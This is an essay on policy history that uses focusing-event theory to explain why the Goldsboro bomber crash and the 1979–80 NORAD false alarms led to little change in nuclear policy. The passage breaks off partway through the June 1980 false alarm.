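# Why nuclear near-misses rarely changed policy: Goldsboro, the NORAD false alarms, Petrov and Able Archer 83

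## What is a focusing event, and what is a nuclear near-miss?

A nuclear near-miss is an event that could have led to an accidental nuclear explosion or a mistaken nuclear war but did not. Many occurred during the Cold War, and historians still argue about how close most of them came to catastrophe. Four of the best known occurred between 1961 and 1983: the crash of an American bomber near Goldsboro, North Carolina; a series of false alarms at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that assessed warnings of missile attack; a false alarm at a Soviet warning centre where Stanislav Petrov was on duty; and Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise that some Soviet officials may have seen as cover for a real attack.

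None of the four cases led to a public push for policy change at the time. This needs explaining, because political scientists have found that sudden disasters can prompt governments to act, sometimes years later. The explanation has to start with how events change policy when they do.

### Kingdon's three streams

The usual account comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who wanted to know why governments take up some problems and leave others alone. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three largely independent streams that run through a political system at the same time. Signé's *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (2026) explains that in the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem that policymakers should address. In the policy stream, analysts and experts develop proposals. The politics stream includes elections,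 lobbying and changes in public mood.

Kingdon compared the policy stream to the "primeval soup" in which life began, in a passage that the University of Utah's *Garbage Can* reproduces. He described ideas floating for years among researchers, congressional staff and officials, who try them out over lunch, in papers and at hearings, and recombine them, though most fade. A solution is therefore usually older than the crisis that draws attention to it, and a crisis may pass without result if specialists have nothing ready when it arrives.

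Change becomes possible when the streams meet in a policy window, a short period in which a recognised problem, an available solution and favourable politics coincide. Someone has to join the streams, and Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs. He defined them as "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas" (quoted by Petridou, Sparf and colleagues in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*). They may be lobbyists, legislators, officials or academics. According to DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, they all devote considerable time, energy and resources to promoting change, and they persuade others that their favoured solution solves the current problem.

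Later scholars whose work Signé reviews split Kingdon's window into an agenda window, in which a problem meets a proposal, and a decision window, in which politicians bargain over whether to adopt the proposal. An event can open the agenda window without changing policy.

Problems often get noticed through statistics, such as a rising crime rate, or through feedback from existing programmes. Kingdon thought these were frequently too weak, and said that problems need "a little push". He called the things that provide this push focusing events. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) lists his three kinds: a crisis or disaster; a symbol that catches on, as the CAT scanner did when it came to stand for the rising cost of American medicine; and a policymaker's personal experience, such as a legislator's child falling ill with a neglected disease.

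A crisis that the public knows about puts outside pressure on officials. A personal experience can influence them without publicity, so even a secret event could sway a president who had been frightened by it.

### Birkland's narrower definition

Thomas Birkland, an American political scientist who studies disasters, thought Kingdon's idea was too loose to test. To compare the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster*, Birkland (1997) narrowed the idea to crises and disasters. He later argued that symbols and personal experiences are not events because they do not happen at a definable time and place. He called a crisis or disaster a potential focusing event if it met several conditions.

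A focusing event must be sudden and relatively rare. A sudden event produces what the economist Anthony Downs called "alarmed discovery", a burst of concern before people have considered what they would have to give up to act. Rarity matters because people get used to frequent events. Birkland suspects that large disasters might stop working as focusing events if they became frequent.

A focusing event must do harm or reveal the possibility of future harm. A lack of victims therefore doesn't rule out a near-miss, though a warning of future harm may do less to change policy than harm already done.

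The harm, actual or possible, must be concentrated on a definable area or on a "community of interest", meaning people with a shared stake. Kingdon's comparison of air and road travel shows why concentration matters. Flying is safer than driving, but a plane crash kills many people at once in one place, while road deaths are spread across the country and over the year.

Finally, policymakers and the public must learn of the event at almost the same time. This condition matters most for the nuclear cases. When everyone finds out together, officials have to respond while the public is alarmed, and critics can offer their own account of what went wrong before there is a settled official one. Officials who learn first can investigate, make repairs and decide what to announce, so the matter may look closed by the time outsiders hear of it.

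DeLeo and colleagues applied Birkland's conditions to COVID-19 and read very strictly the one that policymakers and the public learn of an event "simultaneously". Chinese officials reported a cluster of infections on 31 December 2019, and the first *New York Times* report appeared on 6 January 2020. American health agencies were already at work in that first week, but most of the public paid little attention until February or March. On that evidence, the researchers judged that the pandemic failed the condition. It also failed on suddenness and geographical concentration. Yet it dominated the news and the business of Congress, which passed eleven related laws by the third quarter of 2020. Birkland's conditions are thus better read as a description of how disasters typically gain attention than as requirements for every event. In place of the missing features, COVID-19 had enormous harm that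 kept growing for months.

The word "potential" is there because nobody can tell in advance how much an event will move the agenda. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, a conference draft, Birkland (2019) calls his theory "entirely retrodictive", meaning that one has to wait and observe the effects. Two events of similar size may affect the agenda very differently, depending on whether the public already cared about the subject, how clear the causes are, and whether organised groups are ready to use the event. Even a familiar type of disaster can come to draw less attention. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, a study of Google searches about 18 hurricanes, found that public attention to them fell during the pandemic and stayed lower afterwards.

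Birkland looked for effects within about two years of an event. The opportunity for policy change is short because attention fades, the drawbacks of reform become clearer, and defenders of existing policy often need only hold out until the pressure eases. It also becomes harder over time to attribute a change to the event rather than to something else. He admits that the cut-off is rough, since some effects come and go quickly while others unfold over much longer periods. For secret events, it is also unclear whether the two years should run from the event or from its disclosure.

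### The *Exxon Valdez* and the limits of a disaster

The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill illustrates how a focusing event works. Shortly after midnight on 24 March 1989, the tanker struck a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil, according to the EPA's *Exxon Valdez Spill Profile*. The spill was sudden and did visible damage in a particular place, and officials and television viewers learned of it at almost the same time. Americans across the country saw pictures of oil-soaked birds on shores they had thought of as untouched.

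Congress had by then been stuck for fourteen years on legislation about cleaning up oil spills. The policy ideas already existed, and public outrage added the political support to pass them. According to NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, the Oil Pollution Act passed the Senate 99 to 0 and the House 360 to 0, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on 18 August 1990. That was not quite seventeen months after the spill, well within Birkland's two years. The Act barred from Prince William Sound any tanker that had spilled more than a million gallons after 22 March 1989, which kept the *Exxon Valdez* from returning.

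More than one spill contributed to the Act, however. NOAA notes that a few others occurred before it passed. In June 1990 the tanker *Mega Borg* released 5.1 million gallons off Texas, and in July a collision in the Houston Ship Channel spilled at least another 700,000. Kingdon had observed that people may dismiss a single disaster as a fluke but see a trend when a second follows soon after.

Birkland's early theory implied that a disaster brings the causes of a problem into focus and so helps governments learn how to prevent the next one. By 2019 he considered that account incomplete at best, arguing that events can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend but do not create new politics and policies by themselves. His largest example was the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress quickly passed the Patriot Act, but many of its provisions had been on conservative wish lists for years,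 and the aviation measures that followed drew mostly on proposals that specialists already knew. Birkland's later view is partly a return to that of Kingdon, who had said that focusing events need something else to accompany them.

Three Mile Island is the example closest to a nuclear near-miss. In March 1979 a reactor at the Pennsylvania power station lost coolant and part of its fuel melted. The accident did no visible damage and, by all accounts, killed no one. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, the oil industry avoided Congress where it could, and its representatives preferred to talk about oil spills in general. The nuclear industry was much readier to testify about Three Mile Island because it could argue that the layers of protection had held and the accident was a success. Birkland thinks the industry could argue this because the damage was ambiguous. Opponents of nuclear power could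 read the same facts as a warning. The American nuclear industry's decline began before the accident, since the old closed system of promotion and oversight had collapsed by 1974.

### Two kinds of near-miss

In every near-miss, something went wrong and something else stopped it, so one observer can see a safeguard that worked and another can see luck. In *Too Close for Comfort*, a report for the London institute Chatham House, Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) dispute the common view that the years since 1945 have been an era of successful deterrence, and point to a series of "disturbing close calls". Aghlani (2015), a co-author, writes that the report documents 13 cases, all between 1962 and 2002. He reasons that if risk is probability multiplied by consequences, the risk of nuclear use has been much higher than people assumed. The multiplication is sound, but a near-miss leaves the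 probability uncertain.

Weapons accidents are different from mistakes about an attack. In an accident, a crash, a fire or an electrical fault might set off a bomb without anyone deciding to use it. Engineers can examine the wreckage and establish which safety devices worked. If the devices fail, the likely result is a single nuclear explosion, though in a tense period a government might mistake it for the start of an attack.

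In a mistaken launch, the weapons work as designed, but someone is wrong about what is happening. A warning system reports missiles that do not exist, or one side mistakes the other's exercise for a real attack, and a leader orders what he believes is retaliation. The result could be a full nuclear war. How close a near-miss of this kind came to war depends on what particular people thought and what they would have done next. Physical evidence cannot show either, so historians have to work from logs, intelligence reports and memories, which often conflict.

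### Alert, warning and secrecy

Both dangers grew out of the fear of a surprise attack. A Soviet land-based missile needed about half an hour to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine close to the coast could arrive much sooner. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the US Air Force's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, worried that an attack might destroy its bombers on the runway. Through much of the 1960s it therefore kept some bombers in the air at all times with nuclear weapons on board, a practice called airborne alert. This protected those bombers from a surprise attack but exposed them to the ordinary hazards of flying.

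The bombs had changed as well. In early designs, the crew could keep the fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that produces the nuclear explosion, apart from the rest of the bomb until shortly before use. A crash without it might set off the conventional explosive but could not cause a nuclear explosion. From the late 1950s the United States introduced sealed-pit weapons, which had the fissile material permanently built in and were quicker to use and easier to maintain. Safety now depended on the design of the explosive, which had to go off evenly all round to produce a full nuclear explosion, and on devices that blocked the electrical signal to fire. One of these was the arm/safe switch, which the crew set from the cockpit. The bomb could not produce a nuclear explosion unless the switch was on "arm".

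American satellites, in service from the early 1970s, detected the heat of a missile's exhaust soon after launch. Ground radars picked up the missiles or their warheads some minutes later, once they had risen above the horizon. Because the two kinds of sensor worked on different physical principles, they were unlikely to fail in the same way at the same time, so operators could check one against the other. The Soviet Union built satellites and radars for the same purpose. Even with both, a leader who wanted to launch before the enemy's warheads landed would have had only minutes to judge whether a warning was real.

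Governments and analysts still disagree about whether keeping nuclear forces at lower readiness is safer, according to UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. Some hold that it makes an inadvertent launch less likely, especially in a crisis. Others reply that it weakens deterrence and could tempt an enemy to strike first. In Kingdon's terms, a near-miss could draw attention to the problem without settling which solution to adopt.

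Secrecy covered all of this. American law treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone produced it, and the armed forces classified most records of their war plans and warning systems. From 1967, the Freedom of Information Act allowed journalists and historians to request the declassification (official release) of secret documents, but agencies could refuse and often took years to answer. Soviet citizens had no legal right to make such requests.

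Classification seldom hid everything. People can see an aircraft crash, or read about it the next morning, without learning what state the bombs were in, so the crash can be public while the near-miss is still secret. Birkland's condition of simultaneous knowledge therefore has to apply to the danger as well as to the event.

### The four cases

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Newspapers reported the crash at once, but a government engineer's blunt memorandum on how little had prevented an explosion did not reach a wide audience until September 2013.

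American warning computers falsely showed Soviet missile attacks on 9 November 1979 and again on 3 and 6 June 1980. Newspapers reported the first alarm within days, a Senate report followed in October 1980, and historians published a large set of declassified records in 2012.

On 26 September 1983, Petrov judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. His role became known only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

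From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in Able Archer 83. Accounts based on information from the Soviet defector Oleg Gordievsky made the supposed war scare public around the end of the 1980s. The US government released its most important secret review of the evidence in October 2015.

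## How close did the Goldsboro bomb come to exploding, and who knew?

Soon after midnight on 24 January 1961, a B-52G bomber on airborne alert was heading back to Seymour Johnson Air Force Base, near Goldsboro, with fuel pouring from its right wing. It carried two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs, each with an explosive force of about 4 megatons (4 million tons of TNT).

Bickelman, an engineer at Sandia, the laboratory that designed the bombs' arming and firing parts, reached the base that night with other investigators. His *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base* (1961) records that the crew of a tanker aircraft noticed the leak while refuelling the bomber over the Atlantic. Controllers at the base told the pilot to stay over the ocean and burn off fuel, but the hole grew until the bomber lost 37,000 pounds of fuel in about two minutes. They then told him to land.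 At about 10,000 feet, the pilot was checking that he could still control the aircraft when it apparently lost part of a wing, and he ordered the crew out. Five of the eight men survived. They reported that both bombs were still on board when they jumped, with every switch on "safe".

The empty aircraft broke up over farmland at Faro, about 12 miles north of Goldsboro, and the bombs fell out separately. The Mark 39 was designed to explode on contact with the ground, so its fireball would have drawn up soil and turned it into radioactive fallout. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) estimated that fallout from one such bomb could have reached hazardous levels over tens of thousands of square miles and fatal levels over nearly a thousand.

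### From release to explosion

In a deliberate attack, the crew had to prepare the bomb from the cockpit. Someone pulled a long cord, called a lanyard, to remove the safing pins that held the bomb's arming rods in place. The pilot then turned on a readiness switch, which allowed the navigator to set a separate control box to "arm". The box sent a 28-volt signal to the arm/safe switch, a small device inside the bomb, and turned it from "safe" to "arm". The procedure required both men because safety experts had thought it "too easy to arm a bomb" and wanted a second crew member to confirm the decision, according to a history by former Sandia official William Stevens (cited in National Security Archive, 2022).

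Once the bomb left the aircraft, the rest of the arming sequence was automatic. The fall pulled out the arming rods, which set off a pulse generator. The pulse activated a low-voltage battery and started a 42-second timer. A parachute opened to slow the bomb so that the aircraft could get away. When the bomb had fallen far enough, pressure switches closed and let current from the battery reach the arm/safe switch.

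If the arm/safe switch was on "arm", the current connected a high-voltage battery to the firing set, the unit that fed the detonators. When its 42 seconds ran out, the timer activated the battery, which charged the firing set to about 2,500 volts. On impact, a crush switch in the nose released the charge into the detonators and the bomb exploded. If the arm/safe switch was on "safe", it blocked the current, so the firing set stayed uncharged and the crush switch could not set off the detonators.

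Bickelman and the other investigators called the bombs Weapon 1 and Weapon 2. They found the parts in this condition:

| Part | Weapon 1 (parachute opened) | Weapon 2 (fell free) |
|---|---|---|
| Safing pins and arming rods | Pulled out | Pulled out |
| Pulse generator | Operated | Operated |
| Low-voltage battery | Lit | Lit |
| Pressure switches | All contacts closed | Two contacts closed |
| Timer | Ran its full 42 seconds | Stopped after 12 to 15 seconds |
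| High-voltage battery | Lit | Did not light |
| Arm/safe switch | On "safe" | Dial on "arm", contacts broken |
| Firing set | Not charged | Not charged |

The lanyards ran from the pins to the pilots' compartment. The crew had not touched them, but the aircraft pulled them tight as it tore apart. On Weapon 1, the pins came out so cleanly that their holes were undamaged. Bickelman wrote that the bomb then "went through a normal sequence of events" until the sequence reached the arm/safe switch. The bomb landed upright, with its nose about 18 inches into the soil and its parachute hanging in the trees.

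Weapon 2 left the aircraft at a lower altitude, perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 feet. Its parachute mechanism operated but the parachute never opened, and nobody could explain why. The bomb hit the ground at high speed, broke up and buried itself in wet clay. Diggers did not reach its arm/safe switch until 28 January, when they found the dial pointing to "arm". Jack ReVelle, an officer on the bomb-disposal team, said half a century later that he would never forget his sergeant telling him this.

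Bickelman found that the impact had wrecked the inside of the switch and torn its rotating contacts from the shaft that turned them, so the dial had moved but the contacts had never reached "arm". Even a working switch set to "arm" would not have set off Weapon 2, because the bomb's high-voltage battery had never activated and nothing else could charge the firing set.

Weapon 1 was therefore the more dangerous bomb, although the frightening dial was on Weapon 2. Journalists have confused the two ever since. When a declassified Sandia report appeared in June 2014, Boing Boing's *New truths revealed about 1961* (2014) reported that the bomb with the damaged switch could have detonated if the shock had not damaged the switch's contacts. WTKR's *Newly declassified report details how two nuclear bombs nearly detonated* (2014) wrongly credited the removal of Weapon 1's safing pins with preventing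 the explosion, when their removal had started the arming sequence.

Officials made mistakes too. People at the site concluded from Weapon 2's crater, 5 feet deep and 9 feet across, that the bomb's conventional explosive had gone off. On the day of the crash, a Pentagon official, Herbert Loper, told the chairman of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that it had. He corrected himself two days later, according to the source notes in *Information Supplied by Nuclear Weapons Historian Chuck Hansen*. Yet in 1987 R. N. Brodie of Sandia repeated the error in a secret review of weapons safety, in a passage that Wellerstein reproduces.

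### Did the safety system work?

Experts who agree on every row of that table still disagree about what it means. In a film that Sandia made for its own staff, Stevens noted that some people could say the bomb had worked exactly as designed, while others could say that every switch but one had operated.

In 1961 Bickelman judged that the Sandia parts of Weapon 1 had performed as he would expect in any bomb that left an aircraft with its switch on "safe". ibiblio's *Brush with Catastrophe*, part of an online history of the accident from 2000, reports that Schroeer, a University of North Carolina academic, doubted that either bomb could have gone off by accident. ibiblio also prints an email in which Hansen called it "impossible" for the bombs to fire, because nobody had set the cockpit switch to "arm" and the aircraft's break-up had not accidentally done so. But in the same email he called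 the accident very dangerous and said he knew of no other that had come as close to a full-scale nuclear explosion.

Hansen's "impossible" depends on the switch staying where it was. The harder thing to judge is how easily it could have moved.

Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, thought the switch could have moved quite easily. In a secret memorandum of 22 October 1969 he wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. When an aircraft breaks up in mid-air, its wires tear and cross, and Jones found it credible that a short circuit could send current down the wire that armed the bomb. He concluded that the Mark 39 was not safe enough for airborne alert. Brodie likewise argued in 1987 that because the switch needed only 28 volts and the wire to it might be tens of feet long, no one could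 rule out stray current reaching it in a violent accident.

Switches of this type had also operated inadvertently in "some 30-some incidents", according to an engineer in the Sandia film, who said it was fortunate that the Goldsboro bombs had not had the same trouble. These incidents show that the switch could move by itself, but not how likely it was to do so at Goldsboro. The odds there depend on how often the switch would turn while a bomber was breaking up, and few bombers ever broke up with nuclear weapons on board, so there is little evidence for estimating them.

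Another crash provides a little evidence on that point. On 14 March 1961, seven weeks after Goldsboro, a B-52 carrying two more Mark 39s crashed near Yuba City, California. Those bombs had an improved arm/safe switch, which was supposed to keep even the low-voltage battery from activating while the switch was set to "safe". In one bomb the battery activated anyway. Military investigators thought a short circuit in a cable had probably carried current around the switch. The bomb still lacked most of what it needed to explode, but the crash had sent current where the designers meant to block it, much as Jones later feared. The Pentagon's public summary, reprinted in the Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981), states that the safety devices at Yuba City "worked as designed".

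Critics have sometimes made the Goldsboro accident sound worse by counting the safety devices that failed. The count is five out of six in one well-known version, all but one of six or seven in another, and three out of four in Jones's. The totals differ partly because people were counting different things. Several of the devices counted as failures had not failed. The timer and the pressure switches were there to stop a bomb from exploding too near the aircraft that dropped it, and they would operate in any bomb that fell far enough.

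Only three safeguards could prevent an explosion if a bomb fell from an aircraft whose crew had not armed it: the lock on the bomb rack, the safing pins and the arm/safe switch. When a wing tore and the aircraft broke up at Goldsboro, the lock and the pins failed together. According to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, had argued in 1958 that the risk of an accident was negligible because a bomb needed "four separate control mechanisms" to detonate. A briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero". Goldsboro undercuts that confidence, because multiplying small probabilities in this way is sound only if the safeguards fail independently.

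Two Sandia engineers, J. M. de Montmollin and W. R. Hoagland, saw this within weeks of the crash. They found that the arm/safe switch had worked but that nobody could rely on pins attached to lanyards, and they urged that a modification already under way to replace that arrangement be completed quickly. Jones's judgement looks right on the evidence. Weapon 1 came down with only its last switch preventing an explosion. That switch did not begin to turn, but others of its kind had failed elsewhere, and this was the sort of accident most likely to defeat it.

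### January 1961: a public crash and a secret finding

Officials had already considered how the public might react to an accidental explosion. A secret Sandia study of February 1959, apparently the work of a young physicist named Carl Carlson, in effect warned of a focusing event. The dangers it described included "public and diplomatic reactions leading to disastrous curtailment of military readiness".

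The Air Force announced the crash at once in press releases, and the local evening papers carried the story the same day. They reported that the aircraft had carried two nuclear weapons, that both were safe and that there was no radiation hazard. National press reports called the bombs "unarmed" but warned people to keep away because of the conventional explosives. Bickelman wrote that local editors ran some human-interest stories the next day, then dropped the subject as no longer newsworthy. He praised the Air Force's handling of public relations as highly competent.

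The Air Force began reassuring the public before it had the evidence to support its reassurances. Searchers did not definitely locate Weapon 2 until late on Friday 27 January, three days after the crash, and Bickelman could not examine its parts until the next day. On the day the reassurances began, Loper told the committee chairman in Congress that the explosive in one of the bombs had detonated.

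The headlines for 25 and 26 January listed in UNC Libraries' *This Month in North Carolina History* are about the airmen and the aircraft: "Survivors Relive Story of B-52 Crash", "Trio Dead, Five Safe in Crash of B-52 Jet", "Air Force Wants All Parts from Crashed B-52". The last refers to the base's appeal to visitors who had carried off pieces of wreckage. Sedgwick (2008), in *Bombs over Goldsboro*, notes that the officials who made the appeal did not mention that part of a bomb was also missing. The missing part was the secondary, the fusion stage of Weapon 2, which contained enriched uranium. According to Hansen, crews dug to 42 feet and ran 14 pumps to remove groundwater before giving up in May. Engineers calculated that the secondary lay about 180 feet down, and the Air Force bought the right to stop anyone from digging there.

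The full findings went to a small number of people. Sandia made 21 copies of Bickelman's report. He and a colleague from the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for making the bombs, briefed officials in Washington, including Loper's office. On 27 March, within nine weeks of the accident, the Commission sent the analysis by de Montmollin and Hoagland to the staff director of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. This gave Congress's nuclear specialists a technical account of how far the arming sequence had run.

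More members of Congress did learn the public part of the story. *Time* reported in March that the weapons were hydrogen bombs, and at a hearing that month members of Congress questioned a SAC representative about Goldsboro and other accidents. But they had no public evidence that this crash differed in kind from the others, and the airborne alert flights continued until 1968. Birkland's condition that officials and the public learn of an event together was met only for the crash itself, not for the danger of a nuclear explosion.

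### A claim without confirmation, 1962 to 2012

The public could read about the danger by 1962, when the American nuclear physicist Ralph Lapp wrote in *Kill and Overkill* that the bomb had "six interlocking safety mechanisms", that the fall had set off five of them, and that a single switch had prevented an explosion. He was right about the switch but wrong that the aircraft had carried only one bomb, and his figure of 24 megatons was about six times too high. Writers who wanted to stress the danger repeated that figure for decades, and the Center for Defense Information was still printing it in 1981.

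A year after Lapp's book, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said much the same thing in secret. At a meeting of Pentagon and State Department officials on 26 January 1963, he argued against authorising anyone in advance to use nuclear weapons without the president's order. According to notes quoted by Wellerstein, he described crashes in North Carolina and Texas in which "literally the failure of two wires to cross" had averted a nuclear explosion. The description is technically imprecise, though it fits the short circuit that Jones later worried about. McNamara also said that either superpower might launch a missile by accident. Kingdon had allowed for a policymaker acting on something the public never saw, and here McNamara was using the near-miss to argue his case inside the government.

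In 1969 Jones, the government's own expert, wrote a memorandum responding to a popular account of the accident. "Goldsboro Revisited", with a subtitle about learning to mistrust the H-bomb, corrected mistakes such as the inflated yield but agreed with the account's main point, that only one switch had held. The memorandum was secret, however, and the flights for which he thought the bomb unsafe had ended the year before.

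The government published much less detail. The Air Force first released summaries of 26 nuclear weapons accidents in 1977, and the Pentagon extended the list to 32 in early 1981, after an explosion at a missile silo in Arkansas had revived interest. In its Goldsboro entry, the Pentagon described the wing failure, the parachute, the lost uranium and the easement, and said that no explosion had occurred, but left out the arming sequence. The Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group, reprinted the entry and complained that it did not convey how serious the accident had been.

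The group could quote a new witness, Daniel Ellsberg, the former Pentagon analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. He told the magazine *Mother Jones* in April 1981 that he had seen a classified document supporting Lapp's claim. He stood by this in a later interview for the ibiblio history and repeated his claim that every kind of safety device had failed on at least one of the two bombs. This argument is weak because it combines the completed sequence in Weapon 1 with the broken switch in Weapon 2, and neither bomb had both.

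McNamara eventually said in public what he had said in private. He told a press conference that the arming mechanism had six or seven steps and "went through all but one, we discovered later". The ibiblio text dates the remark to September 1983 but cites the front page of the *Greensboro Daily News* of 16 September 1981. A 2013 NPR story carried by Connecticut Public, *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself*, also gives 1983, citing a book by Rudolph Herzog. Unless the newspaper reference contains a misprint, September 1981 is more likely, because a reference that gives the day and page is more likely to be right than a year mentioned in passing.

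Neither man's statement seems to have led to an inquiry or a change in policy. A former defence secretary had told reporters that an American hydrogen bomb came within one step of exploding in North Carolina, but he no longer held office, the accident was twenty years old, and reporters had no document to print with his account. Within the Air Force, memory of the accident had become unreliable. An official SAC history of 1988 described the alert operation as free of incidents until 1966.

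In 2000 the technical facts became available online when Hansen, who had spent years collecting official records on nuclear weapons, gave ibiblio a detailed account of both bombs. He went through the generator, timers, batteries and pressure switches, and explained that Weapon 1 had not completed its arming sequence because the arm/safe switch had stayed on "safe". His sources included a censored copy of the Sandia analysis. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that information on how close the bombs came to detonation "remained classified until 2013". That is true of Jones's memorandum, but the technical facts had been online since 2000.

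North Carolina acknowledged the danger on a roadside marker it put up in July 2012 in the town of Eureka, three miles from the crash site. The marker is headed "Nuclear Mishap", and its text, which appears in Lawfare's *How the United States Narrowly Avoided "Nuclear Mishap"*, includes the words "Widespread disaster averted".

### The memorandum of 2013

On 20 September 2013 the *Guardian* published Jones's memorandum. The journalist Eric Schlosser had obtained it under the Freedom of Information Act while researching *Command and Control*, his book on nuclear weapons accidents. The newspaper presented it as proof that safety flaws in the arsenal had put American lives at risk, which officials had denied for years. Kelly's *When the Eastern Seaboard Nearly Became a Fallout Zone* reposted a passage from the article in which Schlosser said, "We were told there was no possibility of these weapons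 accidentally detonating." News organisations around the world picked up the story.

Specialists were less excited. Michael Krepon, a veteran arms control analyst, wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *Ghosts in the Machine* (2013) that he could see "nothing new" in the coverage, though he was grateful to Schlosser for finding the document and noted that declassified papers attract the press. A story carried by Connecticut Public described the accident itself as "well known". A writer on a UNC Libraries blog wondered why the affair was getting so much attention when Sedgwick had covered it five years earlier. Readers of the blog soon noticed that Sedgwick and the *Guardian* had named different bombs as the one that nearly exploded. Another reader quoted the argument that what was new was a leading expert contradicting the official line in his own words.

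Anyone who had read Lapp, McNamara or Hansen learned little about the bomb from Jones. But until 2013, a sceptic could dismiss Lapp as a physicist who had got the yield wrong, or Ellsberg as a well-known critic of the government. Jones was much harder to dismiss because he was the supervisor of weapons safety at the laboratory that built the switch. Even so, Wellerstein found readers online who assumed that the fears were exaggerated, or who thought the bomb had contained no nuclear core, confusing it with one that the Air Force had lost off Georgia in 1958.

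Disarmament diplomats made some use of the memorandum, but in the United States it appears to have led to a few weeks of news coverage and no change in policy. By then the airborne alert flights that Jones condemned had been over for 45 years, so readers alarmed by his conclusion had no obvious demand to make of the government.

Later releases reached a smaller audience. In June 2014 the National Security Archive published a heavily censored copy of the analysis by de Montmollin and Hoagland, the release that confused Boing Boing and WTKR. A website called Government Attic obtained a much fuller version in 2021, along with Bickelman's report, and the National Security Archive republished both in November 2022. The Department of Energy had still deleted parts of Bickelman's pages on Weapon 2. On Weapon 1, both reports match what Lapp told the public in 1962, that one switch set to "safe" kept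 the bomb from exploding.

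## Why did the 1979–80 NORAD false alarms lead only to repairs?

The danger at Goldsboro stayed in secret reports long after newspapers stopped covering the crash. But Americans read about the first NORAD alarm within two days, and about the next one, in June 1980, within three. Both houses of Congress looked into the failures. Officials repaired computers and rewrote procedures, but they kept the policy of holding bombers and missiles ready to act within minutes, which made a false warning dangerous.

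NORAD's command post inside Cheyenne Mountain analysed satellite and radar data and sent the results to three other posts: SAC's in Nebraska, the Pentagon's, and a reserve post in Maryland. When something looked like a missile launch, duty officers at the four posts held a missile display conference by telephone. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started measures to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have added the president, but nobody had ever called one.

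Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, counted 3,703 routine display conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, or nearly seven a day. Another 147 conferences dealt with possible threats to North America, and there were also four threat assessment conferences. In each routine case, a sensor had picked up something real, such as a heat source that resembled a rocket, or staff had repositioned a sensor, so these were not false alarms in the usual sense. NORAD spokesmen guessed that computer faults, a separate problem, sent out false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980.

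Birkland thought that events lose their force when they become frequent, and false alarms were close to routine for officials in Carter's White House. After Carter visited the Pentagon's command post, his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, told him there had been seven false alarms since 1960 (Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*). Three months later, Brzezinski's military assistant, Colonel William Odom, reported that year's third threat assessment conference, which ended after seven minutes when NORAD found a computer mistake at a radar site (Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*).

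### The simulated attack of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a huge Soviet missile attack. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) says it had the pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD launched ten fighters. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president could direct a nuclear war, took off without the president or the defence secretary. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) traces the false alarm to a software test on NORAD's computers, in which data from a simulated attack somehow passed into the live warning display.

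Officers caught the error because warning data reached them by two routes. The satellites, and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles, sent their data straight to all four command posts as well as to NORAD's computers. An officer at SAC could therefore compare NORAD's analysis with the sensor data. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the comparison to Carter in a memorandum enclosed with Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars had detected no missiles and the satellites had detected no launches, though both were working normally. Brown wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed such discrepancies within sixty seconds, and that the conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

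Documents that the National Security Archive released in 2020 are hard to reconcile with this. According to them, the screens showed 1,400 missiles, and eight minutes after the warning appeared NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway". If so, NORAD, which was responsible for judging the threat, was wrong for longer than Brown told Carter. NORAD officers also told Senator Hart that December that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start. Brown and the officers both had reason to make the response look quick.

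Accounts also differ on whether nuclear forces went on alert. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says that American bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that no nuclear forces raised their alert level. Brown's account is more reliable on this point because Carter could easily have checked it.

### Twos in place of zeros, June 1980

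At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Within seconds the count jumped to 200. SAC officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but the SAC duty controller still sent crews to their bombers and tankers to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first false reading, the Pentagon's screen also began to show 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 that had supposedly already landed.

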